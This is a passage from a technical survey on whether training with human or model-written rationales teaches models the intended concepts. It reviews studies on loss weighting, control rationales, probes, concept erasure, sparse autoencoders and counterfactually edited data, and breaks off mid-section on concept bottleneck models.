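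Results were less encouraging for naturally occurring correlations. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that training models to explain their answers could improve robustness when examples were scarce but tended to reduce it when they were plentiful. (This Ross is not the one who proposed the gradient penalty.) The results may differ from those with planted cues because of the type of correlation, the models or the amount of data.

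### How much of the loss belongs to the label

An October 2025 study with larger models found that the training format mattered. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) collected 34 Chinese datasets on tasks such as reading comprehension and detecting a writer's stance. A commercial language model wrote a rationale for each example after being given the correct label, and people revised some of these rationales, so the study tests written rationales in general rather than human ones.

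The usual training loss averages over all tokens in a batch. If a label takes one token and its rationale takes 99, the label accounts for only 1% of the average. The model can reach a low loss by writing good rationales while it remains poor at the labels. Shi and colleagues therefore tried a format they call Align, which treats labels and rationales as separate tasks and averages their losses separately. For one example with $T_y$ label tokens and $T_r$ rationale tokens, the loss is

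$$\mathcal L_{\text{Align}}=\frac{1}{T_y}\sum_{t=1}^{T_y}\ell(y_t)+\frac{1}{T_r}\sum_{t=1}^{T_r}\ell(r_t),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy for one token. The label now counts as much as the whole rationale. The table gives the average scores on five tasks for Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models answered directly, except those trained to write the rationale first.

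| Training format | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Separate tasks, one average loss | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Separate tasks, separate losses (Align) | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Only Align consistently beat training on labels alone. Its advantage was 3.6 points for the smallest model but just 0.3 and 0.4 points for the two larger ones. The pattern was similar on reading comprehension, a task left out of training. The smallest model scored 39.4 with Align and 28.2 with labels alone, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored 81.4 and 80.8.

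Shi and colleagues also examined 400 cases in which the 7-billion-parameter Align model answered correctly when it gave the label directly but incorrectly when it wrote a rationale first. In most of these cases, the model misread part of the text and then reasoned consistently from the misreading. The main weakness was therefore in connecting the rationale to the input, which a loss on the wording of rationales trains only indirectly.

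*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that rationales sometimes lower performance and sometimes make models more reliable. The changes in performance and reliability rose and fell together, and both depended on task difficulty.

### Scrambled explanations

We can't tell from Align's higher scores whether the model benefited from the reasons themselves or from having a second thing to predict. A control rationale with the same vocabulary but no argument can help separate the two. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, November 2025) ran such a test on a task close to that of a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train another model on the scores.

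The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a 2023 language model, to rate conversations from 1 to 5 for naturalness, completeness and staying on topic. Three other models produced twelve scores and twelve explanations for each conversation. The researchers averaged the scores and had a model merge the explanations into one. Training with explanations lowered the loss on the test scores in all 18 combinations of six datasets and three qualities. The advantage was less uniform on other measures. For naturalness in one question-answering dataset, the squared error after one pass through the training data was the same with and without explanations, and the absolute error was slightly higher with them.

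Shah and colleagues then replaced the explanations with random words. Dictionary words brought little benefit and sometimes made the ratings slightly worse. Words drawn from the real explanations did better than no explanation, even though they were in random order and came from explanations of other conversations. Words from explanations that accompanied the same score did better still. The original explanations consistently did best.

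One version used random words, drawn from all the explanations in proportion to their frequency. On conversations with chatbots, the squared error was 0.0184 with scores alone, 0.0171 with random words and 0.0126 with real explanations. Random words therefore produced 22% of the improvement that real explanations did. Across the six datasets, this share ranged from 20% to 40%.

The remaining 60% to 80% should not be credited to the reasons, because the model may have benefited from a more detailed label. Unlike the random words, a real explanation describes how good its own conversation is, and a phrase such as "somewhat natural, but repetitive" gives a finer grade than a single number does. Shah and colleagues found that explanations tended to begin with an overall judgement, and that the first 25 to 50 words worked about as well as the full text. Explanations of how confident the rater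 was also helped as much as explanations of the rating.

The researchers also interpret a pattern in the model's layers as a sign of more thorough deliberation. With explanations, the predictions they read off from the later layers were more spread out, while those at the last layer were usually slightly more concentrated. But they compared only real explanations with no explanations, so the same pattern might appear in a model that had learned to write random words after a score.

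### Explanations in the prompt

Explanations can also affect a model without fine-tuning, if a user includes them in the prompt. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026) tested four models on prompts with six solved examples, drawn from those the model had got wrong without examples. Some prompts also contained explanations of the answers, written by people or by a language model. The table gives the average accuracy for common-sense questions (ECQA), for e-SNLI and for SNARKS, a task in which the model picks the sarcastic sentence from two nearly identical ones.

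| | ECQA | e-SNLI | SNARKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six examples without explanations | 79.1% | 72.4% | 58.7% |
| With human explanations | 77.3% | 72.6% | none available |
| With explanations by GPT-4o-mini | 79.9% | 70.1% | 80.1% |
| With explanations by o3-mini | 78.0% | 60.8% | 81.4% |
| No examples, reasoning before the answer | 75.6% | 59.1% | 75.2% |

Human explanations made almost no difference on e-SNLI and slightly lowered accuracy on ECQA. For sarcasm, explanations by other models raised accuracy by more than 20 points. The models already had much of what they needed to recognize sarcasm before seeing any explanations, since they reached 75.2% with no examples when the prompt asked them to reason first. Six labelled examples alone had not been enough for them to use that ability.

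Dhaini and colleagues also swapped the explanations between examples, so that each one explained the wrong sentence. This test used a different selection of examples. On the sarcasm task, accuracy was 81.6% with o3-mini's explanations in their original places and about 75.5% after the swap. The details of each explanation therefore added about six points, and the rest of the gain didn't require an explanation of the right sentence.

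Exchanging the human explanations on e-SNLI lowered accuracy from 76.2% to about 65.6%, so the models were clearly sensitive to their content. On ECQA, exchanging them had practically no effect. Looking only at whether explanations raised or lowered the average score would miss these differences.

### What broad pretraining still leaves out

The sarcasm result suggests that models lack concepts less often than one would infer from their answers. The prompt that asked for reasoning showed that the four models could represent sarcasm. With a plain prompt and no examples, they averaged 56.6% on a task where guessing gives 50%, and a researcher who saw only that score might reasonably have concluded that they could not.

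Hase and Bansal anticipated that better pretraining would give models more knowledge, leaving explanations with less to add. They also expected models to become better at interpreting explanations and task descriptions, so they could make more use of the explanations that do add something. Pretraining on a large range of text contributes to both effects, because the text contains many concepts and many passages in which people explain them. Models therefore probably truly lack fewer of the concepts that people often write about, but pretraining may teach them little about other concepts.

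Local conventions are one kind of concept a model may lack. A model can't learn from general text that index 962 means "compare the 80s with the 40s", and a company's support team may have codes that are just as arbitrary. A written rationale can explain such a convention, which a highlight can't, but it must state the convention in full and be available to the model when needed. A rationale that only mentions the code doesn't help a person or model that is new to it.

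A model can probably follow a description of a new category if it already recognises the properties that the category combines. An example is a type of fraud that appears after the model's training data end, in which a caller pretends to be a relative and asks for payment in gift cards. But if the sign of fraud is the caller's tone of voice and the model receives only a transcript, neither pretraining on text nor a careful description will help, because the transcript doesn't record tone.

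An annotator's private standard may be the hardest of these cases to notice. Suppose an annotator rejects some sales messages as "pushy", meaning that they mention a price before the customer has asked. The model has learned roughly the ordinary sense of the word. If the two senses agree on 85% of the messages, a model that uses the ordinary one gets 85% of the labels right, and on those messages it uses "pushy" exactly where the annotator does. The word makes the wrong concept easier to learn, because the model already has a feature for the word's ordinary sense.

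The model in this example can represent the annotator's standard, since it can detect prices and questions. It could learn that standard from enough messages where the two senses give different answers, or from a rationale that spells out the rule. It is unlikely to get either if researchers remove disagreements from the data. Shah and colleagues kept a conversation in their human-rated test set only if two experts gave it identical scores on all three qualities. This makes the ratings more reliable but removes the conversations that would show where people's ideas of a natural reply differ.

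## How to check whether the rationale taught the concept

The annotator can't tell from a score of 85% on the sales messages which sense of "pushy" the model has learned. Researchers have four main ways to find out more. They can train a second model on meaningless rationales, test the model on inputs where the concept changes but the proxy doesn't, look for the concept in the model's activations, or interfere with it there.

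### Training on meaningless rationales

If models improve as much with control rationales (random, inverted or scrambled ones) as with real ones, the content of the real rationales can't explain the improvement.

The best-known case concerns visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture. Such models often guess from the question alone. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this by changing how common each answer is between training and test. For example, "no" is the more common answer to yes-or-no questions in training, but "yes" is more common in the test. Two methods, HINT (the ranking loss of Selvaraju and colleagues) and SCR (Wu and Mooney, 2019), had raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points, apparently by making models rely on the parts of the picture that people look at.

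In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) retrained both methods with different cues about which image regions matter. They made the inverted cues by subtracting the human importance scores from 1. The table gives test accuracy for UpDn, an attention-based model.

| Cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
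| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

They then tried a penalty that uses no cues at all and pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero:

$$\mathcal L=\text{BCE}(p,a)+\lambda\,\text{BCE}(p,0).$$

Here $p$ is the list of predicted scores for all possible answers, $a$ is the list of correct ones, and BCE is binary cross-entropy. This penalty reached 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training data.

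Shrestha and colleagues attribute all these gains to regularisation, meaning that the extra loss makes the model fit its training data less closely. The ordinary model has learned habits such as answering "no". Any sufficiently disruptive loss weakens those habits, which raises accuracy on VQA-CP. The fall in training accuracy, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 78.0%, supports this explanation. On VQAv2, where answers are about as common in the test as in training, HINT with human cues lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Almost all of HINT's gain on VQA-CP came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2%. On questions whose answer was neither yes, no nor a number, it rose only from 47.2% to 47.5%.

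This account does not fully explain the gain. If a model could fit every score freely, the penalty would multiply each one by $1/(1+\lambda)$, and the highest-scoring answer would stay the same. The gain presumably depends on how a short period of extra training disturbs the model before it reaches that uniform scaling.

Equal overall scores can also hide differences between question types. With SCR, human cues did better than random cues on questions in the "other" category (48.0% against 45.1%) but worse on yes-or-no questions (70.3% against 74.7%). So the content of the human cues may have had some effect. HINT also barely enforced its cues, so we can't learn much from its results about what the rationales could have taught. With human cues, the rank correlation between the model's sensitivity to each region and the human importance scores was only 0.10, against 0.01 for the ordinary model.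 In 70% of HINT's correct answers, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant.

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) looked for a training method in which the highlight's content would matter. They rewarded the model for four things besides a correct answer: answering correctly from the relevant objects alone, having low confidence when given only irrelevant ones, giving irrelevant objects little importance, and matching the highlight's importance scores. They tested UpDn on three datasets with shifted answer frequencies. People made the highlights for VQA-HAT, while those for CLEVR-XAI and GQA came from the known contents of each scene.

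| Accuracy after the shift | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Ranking loss of Selvaraju and colleagues | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| VisFIS, real highlights | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random highlights | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Here the content did matter, and the older ranking loss again achieved little. But comparing real highlights with random ones overstates their value. VisFIS trains the model to give the correct answer from the highlighted objects alone, and a random highlight will often leave out the object in question, which teaches the model to guess. On CLEVR-XAI, real highlights beat random ones by 10.5 points but beat training on labels alone by only 7.0. Part of that 7.0-point gain didn't require highlights, because a model trained on random subsets of the objects, with no other addition, reached 39.1%. Real highlights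 beat this baseline by 4.7 points.

Even if human rationales clearly outperform control rationales, this shows only that the location of the highlight mattered. In the match reports, a highlight on the right clause would help a bag-of-words model more than a random highlight too, because it would direct the model to the word "easily".

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, criticise the tests both sides relied on. They argue that answering properly requires basing the answer on the relevant part of the image (grounding) and reasoning correctly from it, so a sound test would contain no questions that a model can get right without grounding. All four tests they examined, including VQA-CP, contained many such questions. On one made from GQA, UpDn answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but two thirds of its correct answers were ungrounded. On such a test,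 grounding and accuracy can each improve without the other. So the equal scores with human and random cues show that the gain in accuracy didn't come from the cues' content, but not that the cues taught nothing.

Measuring the model's reasons directly doesn't avoid the problem either. Ying and colleagues tried to predict accuracy after the shift by measuring, before it, how well models coped with relevant objects alone, irrelevant objects alone, and changes to irrelevant objects. Accuracy before the shift correlated with accuracy after it at 0.86 by itself and at 0.85 when combined with these measures. Agreement between attribution maps and human highlights, already a poor guide to accuracy in the X-ray experiments, was informative only when the map was faithful, meaning that removing the objects it marked changed the model's confidence. Among the most faithful maps, the model was right about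 90% of the time when the map agreed best with the highlight and about 12.5% when it agreed least. For unfaithful maps, agreement made essentially no difference.

### Changing the concept without the proxy

A test pair consists of two inputs that differ as little as possible. In the match reports, swapping the names in "Reds easily beat Blues" changes the winner but keeps the word "easily". Deleting "easily" removes the proxy but keeps the winner the same. A model that uses word order should change its answer after the swap and keep it after the deletion, while a model that uses "easily" should do the reverse. Both kinds of pair are necessary, because a model that always predicts a win for the Reds passes every deletion test.

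Counting a pair as correct only if both answers are right helps distinguish the "easily" model from one that guesses. Both would score 50% on the individual texts. But the "easily" model gets exactly one text right in each pair of swapped names, so it gets none of the pairs right, whereas guessing would get a quarter of them.

Changes in the score reveal learning that hasn't yet affected the answer. Suppose a model's score for a Reds win goes up by 1 if the Reds are named first and down by 1 if they're named second, and goes up by 3 if "easily" is present and down by 3 if it's absent. Swapping the names in "Reds easily beat Blues" lowers the score from 4 to 2. The model still predicts a Reds win, but its confidence falls from 98% to 88%. It has begun to use word order, and more examples where the two features conflict might be enough to make it answer correctly.

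A test set that breaks only the outside shortcut overstates success because a model can still do well on it by using the proxy, as happened with the match reports. If the proxy agrees with the intended concept in 90% of 200 test examples, only 20 of them distinguish a model that uses the proxy from one that has learned the concept. If it agrees in 99%, only two do. Swapping names avoids this problem because every pair of examples distinguishes the two models.

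Reich and Schultz built a test like this from GQA. Their models received each image as a list of objects with names, attributes and positions. They replaced the object that answered the question, for example a cat with a dog or a bird. This changed the correct answer but not the wording of the question, from which a model might guess. UpDn's accuracy fell from 40.1% on the original test to 16.3% on the altered one, where three other trained models scored between 14% and 21%. On the altered test, correct but ungrounded answers made up only 4% to 6% of all answers.

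These models could nevertheless do the task, scoring between 59% and 64% on the altered questions when Reich and Schultz retrained all four on inputs that always contained accurate information about the relevant objects. Failing a test pair therefore shows that a model doesn't use the concept reliably, not that it can't. The altered questions were also easier in one respect. A system with fixed rules for looking up objects got 39.1% on the originals and 81.2% on the altered versions, probably because the edited object lists always contained the answer, while the original lists came from an imperfect object detector.

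Test pairs can make a model look better than it is if a second proxy changes along with the concept. For example, a model that has learned that the first team named is the winner will pass every swap of "Reds beat Blues" but get "Reds lost to Blues" wrong. A model may also respond to traces of the editing, such as an unusual phrase, instead of the intended change. And test writers have to think of a proxy before they can hold it fixed, which is hard with photographs and long texts.

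### Looking for the concept with a probe

If a model fails the test pairs, a probe can help determine whether it lacks the concept or just doesn't use it. The researcher trains the probe on one layer's activations for inputs labelled for the concept, then tests it on new inputs. The researcher does this for the model both before and after rationale training. If the probe does no better than guessing before rationale training but succeeds afterwards, the training has made the concept easier to read from the activations. If it succeeds both times, the model already encoded the concept, and the rationales could at most have changed how the model used it.

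The probe itself can rely on a proxy. On the original match reports, a probe for word order could score 90% by detecting "easily", so the probe's data should include "easily" equally often for both orders.

A flexible probe might also learn the task by itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, so that "cat", for example, might always count as an adverb. There is no linguistic pattern to find, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

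$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes find parts of speech equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost anything, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

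The control has to hold fixed any other cue that could explain the probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when transplanted. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUC difference of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. The equivalent for a rationale experiment would be to shuffle the concept labels only among texts that contain the same proxy.

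Low selectivity is a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt. It got 74.5% of random part-of-speech labels right, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe. Activations that identify a word already contain the information needed to look up its label. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

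A probe can also fail when the model has the concept. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or the wrong word, or labelled too few examples. The model may also encode the concept in a form the probe can't read. For example, suppose two activations each take the value +1 or −1, and the concept is whether they agree. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, but the network's next layer may compute the answer easily. A more flexible probe would find the concept, but it would do so even in a network that never combines the two values.

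The strongest evidence that a model lacks a concept is a pair of inputs that differ in the concept but produce identical activations. The bag-of-words model turns "Reds beat Blues" and "Blues beat Reds" into the same list, so no probe could tell them apart. Large networks rarely produce exactly the same activations for two texts, so a claim that one lacks a concept has to rest on different probes failing repeatedly, at every layer and with plenty of data.

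A successful probe does not show that the model uses the concept. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that networks trained on the Waterbirds dataset encoded the birds well but still classified images by the background.

### Interfering with the encoded concept

To find out whether a model uses a concept that it encodes, researchers can remove it and see whether the answers change. In the simplest version, a linear probe supplies a direction $v$ of length 1 along which the activations differ when the concept changes. The researcher then subtracts from each activation vector $h$ its component in that direction:

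$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v.$$

If the answers stay the same, the model probably wasn't using the information along $v$. It may still use the concept, though, because networks can encode a property in several directions.

If the answers do change, the proxy may be responsible. Suppose the model relies only on "easily", which it encodes along a direction $u$, and the probe for word order finds a direction $v$ whose cosine with $u$ is 0.9. Erasing $v$ leaves only $1-0.9^2=0.19$ of the signal along $u$, so the answers change, and the researcher may conclude that the model was using word order. Finding $v$ on data where the two features are uncorrelated reduces this risk. Comparing the result with the effects of erasing the proxy's direction and some random ones also helps.

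Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measure sensitivity to a concept without erasing it. A user collects examples of the concept, such as pictures of stripes, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate their activations, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector $v$. If $f(x)$ is the activations for an image $x$, and $h_k$ is the score that the rest of the network computes from them for class $k$, the sensitivity is

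$$S(x)=\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v.$$

This is the rate at which the score for a class such as "zebra" rises as the activations move towards a concept such as "striped". The method's summary score, TCAV, is the share of images in the class for which $S(x)$ is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures for comparison. They keep only concepts whose average score differs significantly from 0.5. This test removed "dotted", for example, which had scored high for zebras at one layer.

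They tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. In some training sets the word always named the object, while in others it was often wrong, so a network could learn to use the picture, the word or both. They used each network's accuracy on photographs without words as an approximate measure of how much it relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, they relied on it more as the words became less reliable. The TCAV scores followed both patterns closely. When 50 people used attribution maps to judge whether the picture or the word mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

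The score depends only on the sign of the sensitivity $S(x)$. If the layers after $f$ are linear, $S(x)$ is the same for every image, so the score for a given vector is either 0 or 1, however small the effect. The size of the sensitivity also matters when checking a rationale, and Kim and colleagues mention that one could measure it. Like any gradient, $S(x)$ describes only the effect of small changes around each input.

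A concept vector can pick up whatever accompanies the concept in its examples. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to "CEO", pinstripes came first. They recommend comparing related concepts directly by training the classifier to distinguish examples of one from examples of the other. For the match reports, the two sets would be reports with the Reds first and reports with the Blues first, with "easily" appearing equally often in each.

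The method can also suggest which rationale to give next. A network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. The method showed that the network treated a kind of aneurysm typical of more advanced disease as a sign of the mild grade. A doctor who saw this result said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysm less weight for that grade.

### Can sparse autoencoders find the concept?

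Probes and concept vectors need labelled examples of the concept. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx\sum_j z_j d_j,\quad\text{with most }z_j=0.$$

Each entry $j$ in the dictionary is called a latent, and many latents appear to have a recognisable meaning. If there were one for sarcasm, a researcher could check whether it activates on sarcastic reviews, but results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this check is too unreliable to show whether a model has a concept.

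In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes that read latents with probes that read the activations directly, on 113 tasks. They added the latent-based probes to five ordinary methods and used validation data to choose the best method for each task. The latent-based probes were chosen for 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average performance on the test data. These probes didn't help when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse than ordinary probes when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example in language. This last weakness matters most for checking a rationale, because the check has to work on inputs that break the usual correlations.

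Failing to find a latent for a concept is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted the error in a particle's reconstructed direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the paper's tests for this error. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that groups of latents matched the annotated attributes of birds better than single latents did. For purple underparts, which are rare in the data, the best match retrieved four pictures without the attribute. Models are also least likely to learn rare concepts from labels, so searching for latents may be least reliable for the concepts annotators most need to check.

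Even when a latent for the concept exists, it can miss many cases. One autoencoder in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) had a latent for words that start with "s". It responded to 77% of them, and 24% of its responses were to other words. Some misses come from feature absorption, in which a more specific latent responds to some cases in place of the general one. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) attributes this to the pressure to use few latents. A latent for sarcasm might likewise fail to respond to sarcastic film reviews because another latent responds to them instead.

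Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the dictionaries contain the right directions. They generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were frequent.

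They also applied the logic of control rationales to autoencoders trained on real language models, holding parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values. On a benchmark of how well individual latents detect concepts, these versions scored 0.69 and fully trained ones scored 0.72. A good score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't prove that the trained latents are meaningful, though they may still be.

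### From results to a diagnosis

No single test identifies what went wrong, but combinations of results can narrow it down. The table is based on reasoning and has not been validated. It assumes that the probes use data in which the concept and the proxy are uncorrelated. A model can match more than one row. A model that has learned a proxy may lack the concept, or may encode it without using it. The probes help distinguish these cases, and so help determine whether the model needs a new feature or only better examples.

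| Real against control rationales | Test pairs | Probes for the concept | Interventions | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ones may still do better, through a proxy | Changing the concept alone has no effect | Fail at every layer, before and after training | No concept direction to test | Concept absent |
| Either result | Changing the concept alone has little or no effect | Succeed | Erasing the concept has no more effect than erasing a random direction | Concept encoded but unused |
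| Real ones do better | Answers follow the proxy when it conflicts with the concept | Either result | Erasing the proxy changes the answers | Proxy learned |
| Both bring the same gain | Responses to the concept are the same as before rationale training | Same result before and after training | Sensitivity to the concept is the same as before | General regularisation only |
| Real ones do better | Answers follow the concept, even in new wordings | Succeed | Erasing the concept changes the answers, and erasing the proxy doesn't | Concept learned and used |

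## Ways to supply the missing concept

If a model relies on a proxy inside the highlight, more highlights of the same kind won't help. The person has to supply something else, such as examples that contain the proxy or the concept but not both, labels for the concept itself, demonstrations of a single feature, or a direction in the model's activations.

### Edited examples

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Other workers did the same for sentence pairs from the dataset underlying e-SNLI. Researchers call the edited copies counterfactuals.

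Swapping the two team names is the smallest edit that reverses the result in the match reports. "Reds easily beat Blues" becomes "Blues easily beat Reds", with the opposite label. If an editor does this to all 1,000 reports and keeps the originals, "easily" and "celebrations" each occur in 500 wins and 500 defeats. Neither word then predicts the result, whereas a highlight could remove only "celebrations" as a cue.

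When each example is paired with an edit that reorders its words and flips its label, a model that can represent word order has to use it to reduce its error. A bag-of-words model receives the same words with both labels, so it can't get more than 50% right. The edits can't give it the concept, but they expose the failure. With highlights instead, the model would have scored 90% and the failure would have been hidden.

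The table gives the accuracy of three models on original and edited film reviews. All of them trained on about 3,400 reviews, either all original or half original and half edited.

| | Original training reviews: original test / edited test | Half edited: original test / edited test |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 85.1% / 54.3% | 83.7% / 87.3% |
| Recurrent network | 80.4% / 59.6% | 81.5% / 92.0% |
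| BERT | 90.2% / 86.1% | 88.5% / 95.1% |

The linear model gained 33 points on the edited reviews, but it sees only a bag of words, so it can't have learned negation or sarcasm. Part of the gain comes from words such as "horror" and "romantic", which linear models had weighted heavily. Editors left these words alone, so each now occurs under both labels. When editors made a negative review positive, they also often inserted "great", "good" and "best", which a bag-of-words model can use.

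Sarcasm was one of the eight common types of edit. In one example, the editor put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and added "who are they kidding?". But the same editor also replaced "captivating" with "mind numbing", and a model could learn the right label from that literal criticism alone, without recognizing the sarcasm.

The edits helped on most other kinds of text too. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews was 85.1% after training on the edited data and 80.0% after training on the same number of original reviews. On sentence pairs, the edits removed the shortcut of ignoring the premise. A recurrent network that saw only the hypotheses got 69% of the original pairs right after training on the full dataset. When trained on the edited pairs alone, it did no better than always guessing the same label, because the same hypothesis now appeared with different labels.

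Each edited review took about five minutes and cost $0.65, and the whole collection cost about $10,800. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated the edits with a language model instead and allowed larger changes to the text. For sentiment classification, their examples worked better than the human edits in some settings.

### Are edits better than highlights?

An edit also shows which words matter, so the words that editors change can be compared with the words that annotators highlight. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) compared them by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. If the marked words determine the label, replacing them should reduce accuracy the most on reviews from another source. Replacing the remaining words should reduce that accuracy less, or even increase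 it, because it destroys shortcuts. The table gives the change in a linear classifier's accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Words that editors changed, scrambled | −11 | −28.7 |
| All other words, scrambled | −10 | +1.5 |
| Words highlighted in Zaidan's data, scrambled | −11 | −16.9 |
| All other words, scrambled | −17.3 | −14.6 |

The edited words fit the prediction well, and the highlighted ones only weakly. With Longformer, a transformer for long texts, the highlighted words fit it too. Accuracy on Yelp fell by 26.4 points when the highlighted words were replaced with random ones, and rose by 3.9 points when the other words were replaced instead. The edits and highlights also came from different sets of reviews, so the comparison can't show which locate the evidence better. Words selected using attention weights or gradients did not show the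 same pattern.

The experiment compares the places that people marked, not the results of training on the marks. Kaushik and colleagues argue that edits are more practical because an edited review is another training example, whereas it is less clear how a deep network should use a highlight.

### How a proxy survives the editing

Swapping names works in the match reports because the editor leaves "easily" in place. Suppose the editors know the newspaper's habits and delete "easily" in four out of five cases when they turn a Reds win into a defeat. Among the 2,000 reports, the word occurs in 500 wins and only 140 defeats. Predicting from it is right 68% of the time, so it is a proxy again, though a weaker one than before.

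Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that workers editing sentence pairs often created a contradiction by adding a word such as "not", so negation words predicted "contradiction" even more strongly than in the original data. On pairs where a negation word does not indicate a contradiction, models trained on edited data were 55.7% accurate, compared with 63.3% for models trained on the same number of original pairs.

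Edits can also make a model ignore good evidence. If every editor turns "eating" into "drinking", a model may rely on verbs and fail when "two children" becomes "three children". Since the editors never changed the number, it is the same under both labels and can't be distinguished from a shortcut in the training data. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples whose edits only inserted words. It scored 79.3% on new insertion edits but 55.0% on edits that changed a negation, compared with 69.3% on the negation edits after training on unedited pairs.

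They also derived when this does more harm than good in a linear model. Suppose the valid features have a total squared strength of 1, the spurious ones are equally strong, and every feature has a variance of 1 within each class. If editors change only some of the valid features, with squared strength $s$, the model's predictions end up further from the ideal model's than without any edits when

$$s<\frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6}\approx0.77.$$

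The result assumes unlimited data and a test in which the spurious features are unrelated to the label. It suggests that editors have to cover most of the valid evidence, which is hard when they are told to change as little as possible. Using a wider range of edits raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a different set of sentence pairs, even with the number of examples held fixed.

The advantage also shrank with more data and better pretraining. On that second set, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with unedited data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% and 73.8%. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) similarly found no advantage over adding the same amount of ordinary data. It still recommends edited examples for testing, and suggests expert guidance might make them more useful for training. Someone who has run the tests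 in the previous section may know which proxy the model has learned, unlike a random crowd worker.

### Labels for the concept itself

Another option is to label the concept directly. In a concept bottleneck model, described by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, one network predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and a second predicts the label from that list alone:

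$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c).$$

For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis. Each training example needs a value $c_j$ for every concept $j$ as well as the label $y$. Joint training minimises

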